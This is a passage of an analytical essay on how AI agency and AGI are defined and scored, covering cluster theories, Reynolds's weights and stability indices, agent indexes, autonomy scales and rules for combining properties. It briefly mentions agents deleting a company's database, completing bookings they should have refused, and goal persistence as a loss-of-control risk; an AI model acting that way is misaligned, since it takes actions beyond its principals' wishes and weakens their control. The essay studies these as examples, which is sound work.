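De Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that a disease's underlying bodily process is a mechanism that makes its symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and likely course tend to occur together. To show that agency is a cluster in this sense, researchers would have to find that goal pursuit, planning and independence occur together across many systems, and then find what causes this, neither of which a counting rule requires.

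Other philosophers have questioned whether the mechanism is needed. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that causal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for the role such kinds play in science, and appeals instead to the stability of the cluster. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's theory neglects many kinds. So agency may still be a useful category even if no mechanism holds its properties together, though it would not be a kind in Boyd's sense.

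### What could hold agency together in an AI system?

In animals, the need to survive may well explain why these properties occur together. An animal has to find food and avoid predators with nobody to direct it, so natural selection favours creatures that pursue goals, look ahead and act on their own. All three abilities also help the animal keep its body going.

Engineers, by contrast, can add or remove each property of an AI system separately. The nightly script works unsupervised without being able to plan, and the chat model can plan but does nothing until a person writes. Both examples are compatible with the cluster view, because a member of a cluster can lack some of its properties. It is harder to say whether anything makes the properties occur together again once they have been separated. If a company makes its coding agent ask for approval at every step, the agent becomes less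 independent but can plan as well as before, and nothing in its design necessarily restores its independence.

The properties may occur together because they depend on each other in difficult work. A system that works alone for hours on a complicated task will meet obstacles, and it is unlikely to get far unless it can plan around them and keep its goal. If so, the properties should go together in systems built for long, varied tasks, but not in systems, such as the script, that repeat a simple task.

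Training may also cause properties of agency to occur together. If developers reward a model only for finishing long tasks without help, they may strengthen its planning, persistence and independence together. Researchers could check this by training a model for one of these properties and measuring whether the others also increase. But training would not fully explain independence, which also depends on the permissions a company grants the model afterward.

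The market could also keep the properties together. Hacking mentions fish forks, a category that affects how wealthy people dine and what silversmiths make. Their habits in turn sustain the category. Similarly, companies that sell "agents" may build in whatever properties buyers expect an agent to have. This would be a real cause of the clustering, but an unstable one, because the cluster would change whenever buyers' expectations did.

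All three are hypotheses, and facts alone don't settle the choice between them. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding which mechanisms define a kind always involves some convention. A researcher who chose training as the mechanism might group systems by how developers trained them, while one who chose the market would group them by what customers use them for. The two researchers could therefore group the same coding agent with different systems.

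### Ten equal weights for general intelligence

Brett Reynolds has applied Boyd's theory to the related problem of defining artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was responding to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations among test scores. Each domain counts for up to 10% of the total score, "to prioritize breadth". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

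Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a total score can hide such a gap, since a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia. They therefore advise evaluators to publish the ten separate scores as well. They also say that other weights could be reasonable.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the weights and the rule for combining scores are still discretionary, even though the list of domains comes from established psychology. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), for example, draws on the same psychology but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out.

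### Reynolds's weights

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, made up of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together under stress. In people, these mechanisms include brain development, memory consolidation and control of attention. If some abilities do more than others to hold the cluster together, weighting them all equally misrepresents it. Reynolds gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storage. He argues that a slow system can still learn, whereas one that retains nothing is "missing something constitutive".

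He proposes to give each domain *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = *λg*ᵢ + *μs*ᵢ, where *λ* + *μ* = 1 and *λ* lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

Here *g*ᵢ comes from the domain's loading in human studies, which measures how strongly it relates to a general factor of intelligence. The term *s*ᵢ is a judgement about how much the other abilities depend on this one. Reynolds divides each set of values by its total so that the weights add up to 1. Evaluators would report the equal-weight score beside the range of scores from varying *λ*.

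Reynolds offers one set of weights as an illustration. The table applies them to GPT-5's scores from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Domain | GPT-5's score in the domain | Points under equal weights | Reynolds's weight | Points under Reynolds's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 70% | 7 | 14% | 9.8 |
| Knowledge | 90% | 9 | 13% | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 100% | 10 | 13% | 13.0 |
| Working memory | 40% | 4 | 12% | 4.8 |
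| Reading and writing | 100% | 10 | 12% | 12.0 |
| Visual processing | 40% | 4 | 8% | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 60% | 6 | 8% | 4.8 |
| Long-term storage | 0% | 0 | 7% | 0 |
| Long-term retrieval | 40% | 4 | 7% | 2.8 |
| Speed | 30% | 3 | 6% | 1.8 |
| **Total** | | **57** | **100%** | **63.9** |

Reynolds's weights raise GPT-5's score by almost seven points, although GPT-5 has no long-term storage. A system that scores 90 in every other domain and 0 on storage also gains, from 81 under equal weights to 83.7 under his. He objects that equal weights penalise a lack of storage too little, but his own weights penalise it even less. His scheme gives storage less weight than auditory processing, although he writes that it favours systems that excel at storage over those that excel at hearing.

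Part of the reason is that the human theory has a single factor for storage and retrieval. Reynolds splits it into two domains and gives each 7%, so together they weigh as much as reasoning, whereas equal weights would give them a combined 20%. The larger problem is the use of human loadings. A loading reflects how differences between people in one ability correlate with differences in the others. Almost everyone who takes these tests can form new memories, so we can learn little from their results about a mind that cannot. Reynolds acknowledges that loadings are correlations and that nobody can ethically disable a person's memory to measure its causal importance.

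The second term of the formula is meant to represent causal importance, but the formula limits its influence. Suppose storage had a human loading of 7% after normalisation. For its weight to rise above the 10% it has under equal weights, the structural term would have to exceed 14.5% when *λ* is 0.6 and 37% when *λ* is 0.9. Reynolds hopes to add a third term, based on experiments that strengthen one component of an AI system and measure how much more stable the whole becomes.

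### Do the stability indices catch missing memory?

Reynolds's second proposal does more to solve the problem. He objects that evaluators usually test a system once, so they cannot tell a lasting ability from one that disappears the next day. He therefore adds three indices, each ranging from 0 to 1.

The profile index measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change. Evaluators test the system in all ten domains, then test it again after delays of up to a week, without tools, or with reworded questions. They correlate each new set of scores with the original set, average the correlations as *r*, and calculate (1 + *r*)/2. A result of 0.5 means the two patterns are unrelated. If every score falls by half, the pattern is unchanged and the index stays at 1, so Reynolds would also report the change in level.

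The profile index does not detect missing memory. A system that scores 90 in nine domains and 0 on storage, and gets the same scores a week later, has a perfectly stable profile. A model whose parameters never change may also score well on this index without any mechanism that restores lost abilities. In this respect, Reynolds's tests fit Slater's stable clusters better than Boyd's homeostatic ones.

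The durable-learning index measures memory directly. Evaluators teach the system new items, test it immediately, and retest it after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. The index is the average share of the first score that the system keeps on the later tests. If a system scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, the shares are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the index is 0.5.

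A system without long-term storage should score close to zero, provided the items are new to it. The formula does not subtract what the system knew before the lesson. If a system could already answer 60% of the questions, answers 80% after the lesson and later drops back to 60%, the index is 0.75 although the system has retained nothing from the lesson. Reynolds would leave out items that a system already knows almost perfectly, but that would not solve this problem. Invented facts would make better test items.

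The error-decay index measures whether a system corrects its mistakes over about five attempts. It multiplies the overall improvement by a penalty for getting worse along the way. Suppose the error rate goes from 80% to 50%, then 60%, 30% and 20%. The rate fell by three-quarters overall, but one-eighth of the total movement was upward, so the index is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66.

Reynolds then combines the three indices by taking their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. With values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the combined index is about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. If durable learning is zero, Reynolds replaces the zero with one-millionth, and the combined index drops to about 0.01. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also applies geometric means to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues.

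The indices therefore detect what the weights miss, but only by making durable learning close to a necessary condition. Reynolds says that membership of a cluster comes in degrees and that its mechanisms can partly replace one another, but because he multiplies, the other mechanisms can hardly replace one that is missing. His account mixes the two forms of definition, and it relies on the necessary condition to answer his objection about memory.

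Reynolds sketches three tiers of regulatory oversight, the lowest of which applies to systems with a weighted score above 60% and a combined stability index above 0.75. The system that scores 83.7 with no storage would fall outside even that tier, even though a regulator worried about what it could do in a single session might want to monitor it. Reynolds says his thresholds are only illustrative, but the problem comes from requiring both scores.

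The tests also depend on where evaluators draw the boundary of a system. Reynolds distinguishes tools that extend an ability from tools that substitute for a missing one. In his invented example, two systems each score 80% on retrieval. One falls to 65% without its database, so it has some ability of its own. The other falls to 20% without the text in its context window, the material it can read at one time. But a coding agent that keeps notes in a file and reads them the next day would fail a memory test that forbids tools, even though the notes are a permanent part of the product its users buy.

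Reynolds did not test any AI system, and the scores in his examples are invented, but he makes testable predictions. Improving a system's durable learning should help its planning and tool use more than its speed or its answers to single factual questions. If two systems have similar total scores, the more stable one should perform better within six months of deployment. He says researchers should abandon or substantially revise the framework if stability predicts no outcome that matters in use.

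Evaluators could not apply his weights to agency even if these predictions came true. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, the psychometric definition of AGI excludes autonomous agency, so the human loadings behind the weights do not measure it. The experimental method could still be useful. An evaluator could remove the part of a coding agent that writes plans and record whether the agent still pursues its goal and works without help. If the agent found another way to plan, that would be some evidence of the kind of mechanism Boyd's theory requires.

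## How do current frameworks for AI agents define agency and autonomy?

The psychometric definition of AGI leaves agency out, so people who catalogue, compare and regulate AI agents have written their own frameworks. Most of these frameworks resemble cluster definitions, because they list several properties that a system can have to different degrees. But nearly all of them also include a minimum on one property that high scores on others cannot make up for. This minimum is explicit in some frameworks, while in others it appears only in the wording of the lowest level of a scale or in the rules for choosing which products to study.

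### A combination that became a checklist

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presents the first public database of AI agents in use. Following Chan and colleagues (2023), it loosely describes agents, without proposing a definition, as systems that have a combination of four properties "to some significant degree". These are underspecification (the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so), directness of impact (its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation), goal-directedness (it acts as if it were pursuing an objective) and long-term planning.

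The word "combination" leaves open whether a system needs all four properties, and "significant" leaves open how much of each. To decide which systems to include, Casper and colleagues compared them with ChatGPT-4o, a chat product that could search the web and summarise what it found, and excluded any that did not have meaningfully more agency. They also excluded systems that could not take on an open-ended range of tasks, such as tools that only propose fixes for reported software faults. None of the four properties requires this breadth, so it works as a fifth condition. They indexed 67 systems.

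Comparing a system with one reference product is easy when the system beats the reference on every property, but it gives no clear answer when the system plans better than the reference and has less direct impact. Chat products also keep gaining tools, so a rater who used a later one as the reference could exclude systems that qualified in 2024.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), repeats the phrase about a combination of properties but replaces the comparison with a revised list of four properties, all of which it requires.

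| Property | What the system must be able to do | Test in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make consequential decisions without continuous input from a user | At least the second of five levels on a scale of user involvement |
| Goal complexity | Pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals | At least three tool calls without help, from a task description that does not spell out the steps |
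| Environmental interaction | Change its surroundings substantially, rather than only converse | Write access to a computer, and a choice of tools |
| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks | No specific test |

An annotator can check most of these requirements in a product's documentation, whereas "some significant degree" would be difficult to check. But the minimum number of tool calls is arbitrary. A system that reliably makes only two doesn't qualify, while one that makes three may, even though agency doesn't seem to change at that point.

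Staufer and colleagues also required each product to have a large impact and to be practical to study. A product met the impact requirement if it had any one of three features, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to meet all the practical requirements, which included being publicly available and needing little set-up. They selected 30 agents from 95 candidates: 12 chat products, 5 that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 that automate work in companies.

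One of the practical requirements excludes products that work in a single field. The index includes Claude Code, which its developer advertises as a coding agent, because it can do general work by writing code. GitHub Copilot is excluded because it only helps with programming. The coding agent among the four test cases could therefore meet every agency requirement and still be left out. Staufer and colleagues say they are not choosing among definitions of agency, so their four requirements are best read as rules for selecting influential products.

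### Dung's five dimensions

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes describing each system by a profile of separate scores on five dimensions, with no total. Such a profile may be more useful to a philosopher comparing animals, robots and language models than the yes-or-no answer a database needs for each product.

Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek certain states in many kinds of situations and to maintain them despite disturbances. Even bacteria are somewhat goal-directed, because they avoid harmful stimuli. A system is more goal-directed if it works out the value of possible outcomes before it acts, instead of repeating actions that have turned out well. Autonomy begins with the ability to start an activity without someone else's intervention, and increases as the system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability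 to affect the world without someone else's help.

The remaining dimensions require some intelligence. A planning system has learned that one outcome can be a step towards another, and it scores higher the further ahead it can plan. Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

Dung rejects a single score for agency because one system may have more agency in some respects and another in others, in which case it may be meaningless to ask which has more overall. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on the other four dimensions, and a total score would hide this difference. He also argues that the dimensions reflect different theories of agency, and that no single theory can explain everything people want the concept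 to explain.

His account does allow some overall comparisons. System A has higher agency than system B if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule doesn't require weighting the dimensions, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

Dung also concludes that a system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on every dimension of the profile and is not an agent. For example, he denies that a robot that chooses its movements at random has any autonomy or efficacy, even though it can move around and knock things over without help. His reason is that behaviour without a goal has no systematic purpose.

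Minimal goal-directedness is also sufficient for agency on his account, because a system is a non-agent only if it fails to meet the minimum on every dimension. Goal-directedness alone therefore determines whether something is an agent, and the other four properties describe what kind of agent it is.

Dung's test for this property is lenient. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. A chess program passes, as does a sufficiently complex language model, whose goal is to predict text accurately. A thermostat probably passes too, since it restores the room to about 20 °C after each disturbance, though a sceptic could reply that we learn everything we need to know from its two switching temperatures.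 Dung could accept a thermostat as an agent without much difficulty, because its profile would show how little agency it has.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel provide the most detailed scales in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which they wrote for regulators and developers. They compared seven definitions from computer science and found autonomy, efficacy and goal-directed behaviour in all of them. Not every definition explicitly includes their fourth property, generality, but they include it because researchers have long been interested in it and it affects how widely a system's risks can spread. Unlike Dung, they do not ask whether a system has beliefs or anything else resembling human mental states.

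*Nature* published a new version of the paper in August 2026. Its abstract, reproduced on the research site The Living Library, uses the same four dimensions and again combines them into profiles. The levels below come from the 2025 version. The "principal" is whoever directs the system, usually a person or a group.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Cannot perform a task in any domain |
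| 1 | Performs one automated task, with everything else under direct oversight | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Performs most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Several domains that call for different abilities |
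| 4 | Performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Performs all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. They give efficacy a separate table because they derive it from two judgements, how much the system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people.

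| Impact on the environment | Simulated environment | Environment reached through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The matrix has no obvious place for software that acts directly on live computer systems. An agent that deletes a company's database is not in a simulation, needs no person to carry out its decision and handles no physical object. The columns also do not clearly separate an AI adviser that recommends trades from one that executes trades worth millions, a contrast Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw themselves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance, and a fourth column for live digital systems would cover these cases.

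They used the scales to draw up profiles of four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, but people have to start and end its games, so it gets 3 for autonomy. It gets only 1 for efficacy because it can affect only a simulated game. The car gets 4 for efficacy because it changes the physical world in ways that people can't always undo. It gets 2 for generality because all its tasks are part of driving.

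Given these profiles, Dung's rule for overall comparisons ranks only three of the six possible pairs of systems. Claude with tools has higher agency than both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the car has higher agency than AlphaGo. The rule doesn't rank the car against Claude, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy, equal goal complexity and less generality.

Two of the four scales contain a necessary condition for agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an entity is not an agent if it has no goal or if it cannot interact with and influence an environment. They don't say the same about the bottom levels of autonomy and generality, so a system that acts only as its principal dictates could apparently be an agent with no autonomy. Their wording on efficacy is inconsistent, because they also say that "an AI agent" can occupy the observation-only level.

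This floor excludes very little. The thermostat pursues one goal directly and affects the temperature of a real room. A minor impact on a physical environment scores 3 for efficacy in the matrix, so the thermostat would score the same as Claude with tools and higher than ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the scales for AI systems and do not rate thermostats, but the example shows how highly the matrix scores even slight physical effects.

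Frameworks that use the same terms can also give conflicting ratings. Dung holds that ChatGPT lacks minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and that language models without added tools lack minimal efficacy because they only produce text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for both autonomy and efficacy because it composes its replies unaided and the replies can influence what people decide. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a rating from one framework applies in the other just because the dimensions have the same name.

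### Minimum requirements with grades above them

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines a floor and dimensions openly. Bent prefers the word "agenticness" because "agency" brings in philosophical questions about intention and moral standing. To count as an agent, a system must meet three requirements:

- It changes its environment in ways that last and that someone can observe or measure.
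- It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and can adapt those goals to its environment.
- It keeps a representation of the state of its environment, which persists between interactions.

Evaluators would then rate the systems that meet the minimum requirements on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time, aided by memory), learning and autonomy. Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. The first three are graded versions of the minimum requirements, which do not include learning or autonomy. The omission of autonomy is surprising because Bent quotes a 1999 textbook's claim that autonomy was the only point of general agreement about agents.

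Bent applies the minimum requirements inconsistently. Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed set of rules, partly because they do not learn. But learning is not a requirement, and a standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies even though Bent says it cannot improve through experience. The simplest fix is to exclude expert systems only because they do not act on their environment, a reason Bent also gives.

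Bent rates the vacuum cleaner at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals, and at the intermediate level for temporal coherence and autonomy. He bases such ratings on descriptions of what the systems can do, and presents them as illustrations rather than measurements. The ratings also depend on how generously a rater interprets the minimum requirements. Bent counts navigating a room and returning to the charger as a simple multi-step strategy, but a stricter rater could say the robot follows a routine without planning.

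*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes two thresholds set by Bommarito and colleagues. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. To be an agentic system, it also needs iteration (it repeatedly perceives and acts), adaptation (it changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and termination (it has a defined stopping condition).

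The last requirement, a stopping condition, conflicts with older ideas. Franklin and Graesser argued that a payroll program is not an agent, partly because it runs once and stops. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) still lists persistence as one of four properties of agentic systems, along with autonomy, goal-directedness and operation in open environments. A system can be persistent and have a stopping condition, as when a coding agent works for hours until the tests pass. But a thermostat that runs all winter never finishes its job, so under this requirement it can have only minimal agency.

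Liu and colleagues use a modified version of this classification in a risk assessment for companies. They treat action as inapplicable to some types of system, such as assistants that only look up information, and grant these systems minimal agency if they have a goal and perception. Action is therefore no longer a necessary condition for minimal agency, since assessors can waive it for systems that fail it. The change has limited consequences in their assessment because the classification does not affect the final risk rating.

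The table applies each framework's minimum requirements to the four test cases. Dung attributes goals to language models, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a chat model, and Bent excludes simple chatbots. The other verdicts come from applying the requirements to the descriptions of the systems.

| System | Staufer and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent | Bommarito and colleagues, minimal agency |
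|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
| Chat model without tools | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only if producing text counts as acting |
| Coding agent | Yes, if its range of tasks is wide enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a record between tasks | Yes |
| Nightly script | No | Open to argument | Open to argument | No | Probably |

The lists also reflect their intended uses. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal limits on agency, so it measures agency by properties that might make a system hard to control: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. A system that breaks a difficult goal into subgoals but drops the goal as soon as someone objects could score high on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity and low on goal persistence. A regulator worried about loss of control might consider that system fairly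 safe.

### Autonomy by task and by the user's role

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define levels of autonomy by the tasks that a system can perform without direction. Feng and colleagues define them by what is left for the user to do:

1. As an operator, the user directs everything the agent does.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works together with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
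4. As an approver, the user gives permission only in specified risky situations.
5. As an observer, the user can only monitor the agent.

An autonomy scale based on tasks needs a list of tasks. Engineers have one for cars because driving is well defined, but an AI agent's job is often open-ended. A thermostat could be at level 1 because it performs a single automated task, or at level 5 because it performs all its tasks without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at level 3 because they count starting and ending games among its tasks. If they had counted only the choice of moves, its level would be higher.

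A scale based on the user's role avoids this problem, because a rater only has to observe who does what, but it doesn't measure how much the system can do. The thermostat and the nightly script both belong at level 5, above a highly capable coding agent that must ask before publishing anything. Feng and colleagues intend this, because they treat autonomy as a design decision rather than an ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels partly measure ability, because they describe what a system "can" do.

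The two scales do not convert easily into each other. The coding agent in the test cases works alone except at a few risky steps. That makes the programmer an approver, so the agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it fits level 3, because it does most tasks alone and needs input for critical decisions. But Staufer and colleagues treat that level as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, so a rater who used their conversion would place the agent two levels lower than a rater who applied Feng and colleagues' scale directly.

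A product in the 2025 AI Agent Index can also have several levels. According to the index's website, chat agents range from level 1 to 3 and browser agents from 4 to 5. Agents for companies are at level 1 or 2 while a user sets them up, and often at levels 3 to 5 once they are running, when events can trigger them without anyone's involvement. Level 1 is below the index's minimum for inclusion, which makes sense only if the minimum applies to the highest level a product can reach.

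*Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on AI law, criticises definitions that treat autonomy as a single quantity. It argues that they miss the shift from systems that produce one output at a time to systems that run in a loop with tools. Rules built on these definitions therefore don't cover what determines an agent's abilities, such as its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its permissions and the code that runs the loop. A chat model and a coding agent differ in this way even if they contain the same language model. But agents that all run in loops can still differ in how long they work and which steps need approval, so a regulator would want to know both a system's design and its level of autonomy.

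### Is agency a property of one system?

All these frameworks treat agency as a property that systems have to varying degrees. Critics who draw on the social sciences object that this is too individualist. If agency is relational, meaning that it arises between a system and the people, tools and institutions around it, it can't be defined by listing the properties of one system.

Suppose the coding agent publishes a repair. The programmer chose the fault and approved the change, colleagues wrote the tests, and the company gave the agent access to the project. Without the tests, the same software could not check whether its repair had worked, and without access it could only suggest one. An evaluator who credits the agent with the whole achievement overlooks what the people, tests and access contributed.

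The best reply is that evaluators can also list and measure relational properties. An object's weight depends on the planet it is on, but we can still measure it if we specify the planet. Several frameworks already take this approach. Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy describe a relation between an agent and its user. Bent, following the philosopher Vincent Müller, calls autonomy both relational and graded. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the same underlying model's profile "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools, and suggest reassessing agents for each deployment.

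This reply keeps the lists usable, but each score then describes a system in one setting rather than a model or product in general. For example, a regulator could not look up a single autonomy level for a business AI agent that is at level 2 during set-up and level 5 in operation.

Critics can go further and deny that anyone can separate the agent's contribution from everyone else's. Evaluators could respond by replacing the coding agent with a weaker one, keeping the tests, permissions and people the same, and recording what changes. That would measure the difference the agent makes in one setting, which may be all a regulator needs to set conditions for its use. It would not measure any agency the software has apart from its setting, and on the relational view it has none.

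The objection applies more to some properties than to others. A company can change an agent's autonomy or efficacy in a minute by withdrawing a permission. This would presumably not change whether the agent has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, as Dung's intentionality dimension requires.

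## How does the rule for combining properties change the verdict?

Evaluators who agree on a system's setting, the properties to rate and every score can still disagree about whether the system is an agent if they use different combination rules. A combination rule is a formula that turns the scores into a total or a yes-or-no answer. It determines how far a strength in one property can make up for a deficit in another, an effect called compensation.

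### Five rules

Suppose a rater gives a system *n* scores, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each between 0 and 1. Five rules cover most of the definitions discussed so far.

- **Minimum:** the result is the lowest of the scores.
- ***m*-of-*n* count:** the system qualifies if at least *m* of its *n* scores reach a cut-off *c*.
- **Weighted mean:** the result is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1.
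- **Geometric mean:** the result is (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*), the *n*th root of the product.
- **Floor plus mean:** the result is the weighted mean if a chosen property reaches its floor, and 0 if it does not.

Judging a system by its lowest score corresponds to treating every property as a necessary condition, because the lowest score reaches a cut-off only if all the others do. Counting the properties a system has is the simplest cluster definition.

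Under an equally weighted mean, a system can offset a loss of 0.1 on planning with a gain of 0.1 on any other property. Under a geometric mean, a system that halves one score has to double another to keep the same result, and nothing makes up for a zero. The minimum allows no compensation because the lowest score sets the result. A count of the properties that reach a cut-off lets one property substitute for another, but a perfect score counts the same as one that just reaches the cut-off.

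### The rules applied to the four test cases

The scores in this table are invented, but they are roughly what a rater might give the four test cases. Another rater could dispute many of them. The chat model gets 0.5 for memory because it can refer back to earlier messages in a conversation, and the script gets 0.4 because its archive is a crude record of what it has done.

| System | Goal pursuit | Effect on environment | Independence | Memory | Planning |
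|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat model without tools | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Coding agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Nightly script | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The rules give the following results, with equal weights and, in the last column, a floor of 0.4 on goal pursuit.

| System | Minimum | Number of scores of at least 0.4 | Mean | Geometric mean | Floor plus mean |
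|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat model without tools | 0.1 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Coding agent | 0.6 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Nightly script | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The coding agent ranks first under every rule, but the order of the script and the chat model depends on the rule. The script has the higher arithmetic mean because its independence and its effect on files offset its inability to plan. The chat model has the higher geometric mean because, unlike the script, it has no score of zero.

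Only the coding agent meets a definition that requires at least 0.4 on each of the first three properties. If at least 0.4 on any three of the five is enough, the chat model and the script qualify too. The chat model scores at least 0.4 on goal pursuit, memory and planning, and the script does so on effect on the environment, independence and memory, so memory is the only qualifying property they share.

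Geometric means are very sensitive to scores near zero. If a second rater gave the script 0.1 for planning, perhaps because the script checks each file's age before moving it, its mean would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.37 and exceed the chat model's. Raters who use the geometric mean therefore need to agree closely on the difference between "none" and "hardly any".

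### Floors, caps and spread

With a floor, the verdict can depend more on which property has the floor than on the scores. A floor of 0.4 on goal pursuit excludes the thermostat and the script. The same floor on effect on the environment would exclude the thermostat and the chat model, while the script would keep its mean of 0.50. Floors also create a sudden drop, since a system that scores 0.39 on the chosen property gets nothing.

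Capping the overall score is a more gradual rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that looks for failures in records of what AI agents did. It averages the scores from several checks, weighted 3, 2 or 1, but the overall score cannot exceed the lowest score on any critical check. The check on the final outcome normally has the lowest weight, but it becomes critical if the outcome is wrong, for example when an agent completes a booking it should have refused.

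Suppose an agent scores 95 out of 100 on two critical checks and two important ones, but 10 on the final outcome. Its average would be 87 if the outcome were a low-priority check, but its total could be no higher than 10 if the outcome were critical. AgentPex scores how well an agent performed, but the same formula could combine scores for agency. If goal pursuit were the only critical property, the thermostat and the script would each score 0.2, and the chat model would stay at 0.38.

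A rule can also allow compensation but report how much of it took place. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of autonomous agents, adds up weighted risk scores across dimensions and contexts, then calculates their variance, which measures how widely they spread around the average. For the invented scores, the variance is 0.152 for the script and 0.006 for the coding agent. The script's higher variance shows that it is very good at some things and useless at others, whereas someone who saw only its mean of 0.50 might take it for a moderately capable agent. They would still need the separate scores to find out which things it is good at.

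### Which verdicts survive a change of weights or cut-off?

Evaluators can test a verdict with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the choices they find hardest to justify and check whether the verdict stays the same. Weights are an obvious choice to vary, whether they come from judgement, as Reynolds's partly do, or from the loadings in a factor analysis.

| System | Mean with equal weights | Goal pursuit and planning count double | Effect on environment and independence count double |
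|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Chat model without tools | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Coding agent | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Nightly script | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the coding agent qualifies under all three sets of weights. The script also qualifies under equal weights, the chat model when goal pursuit and planning count double, and the script and the thermostat under the third set, shown in the last column. All three sets are easy to defend. Someone who thinks of agents as deliberating will favour the second, and someone who worries about unsupervised machines will favour the third.

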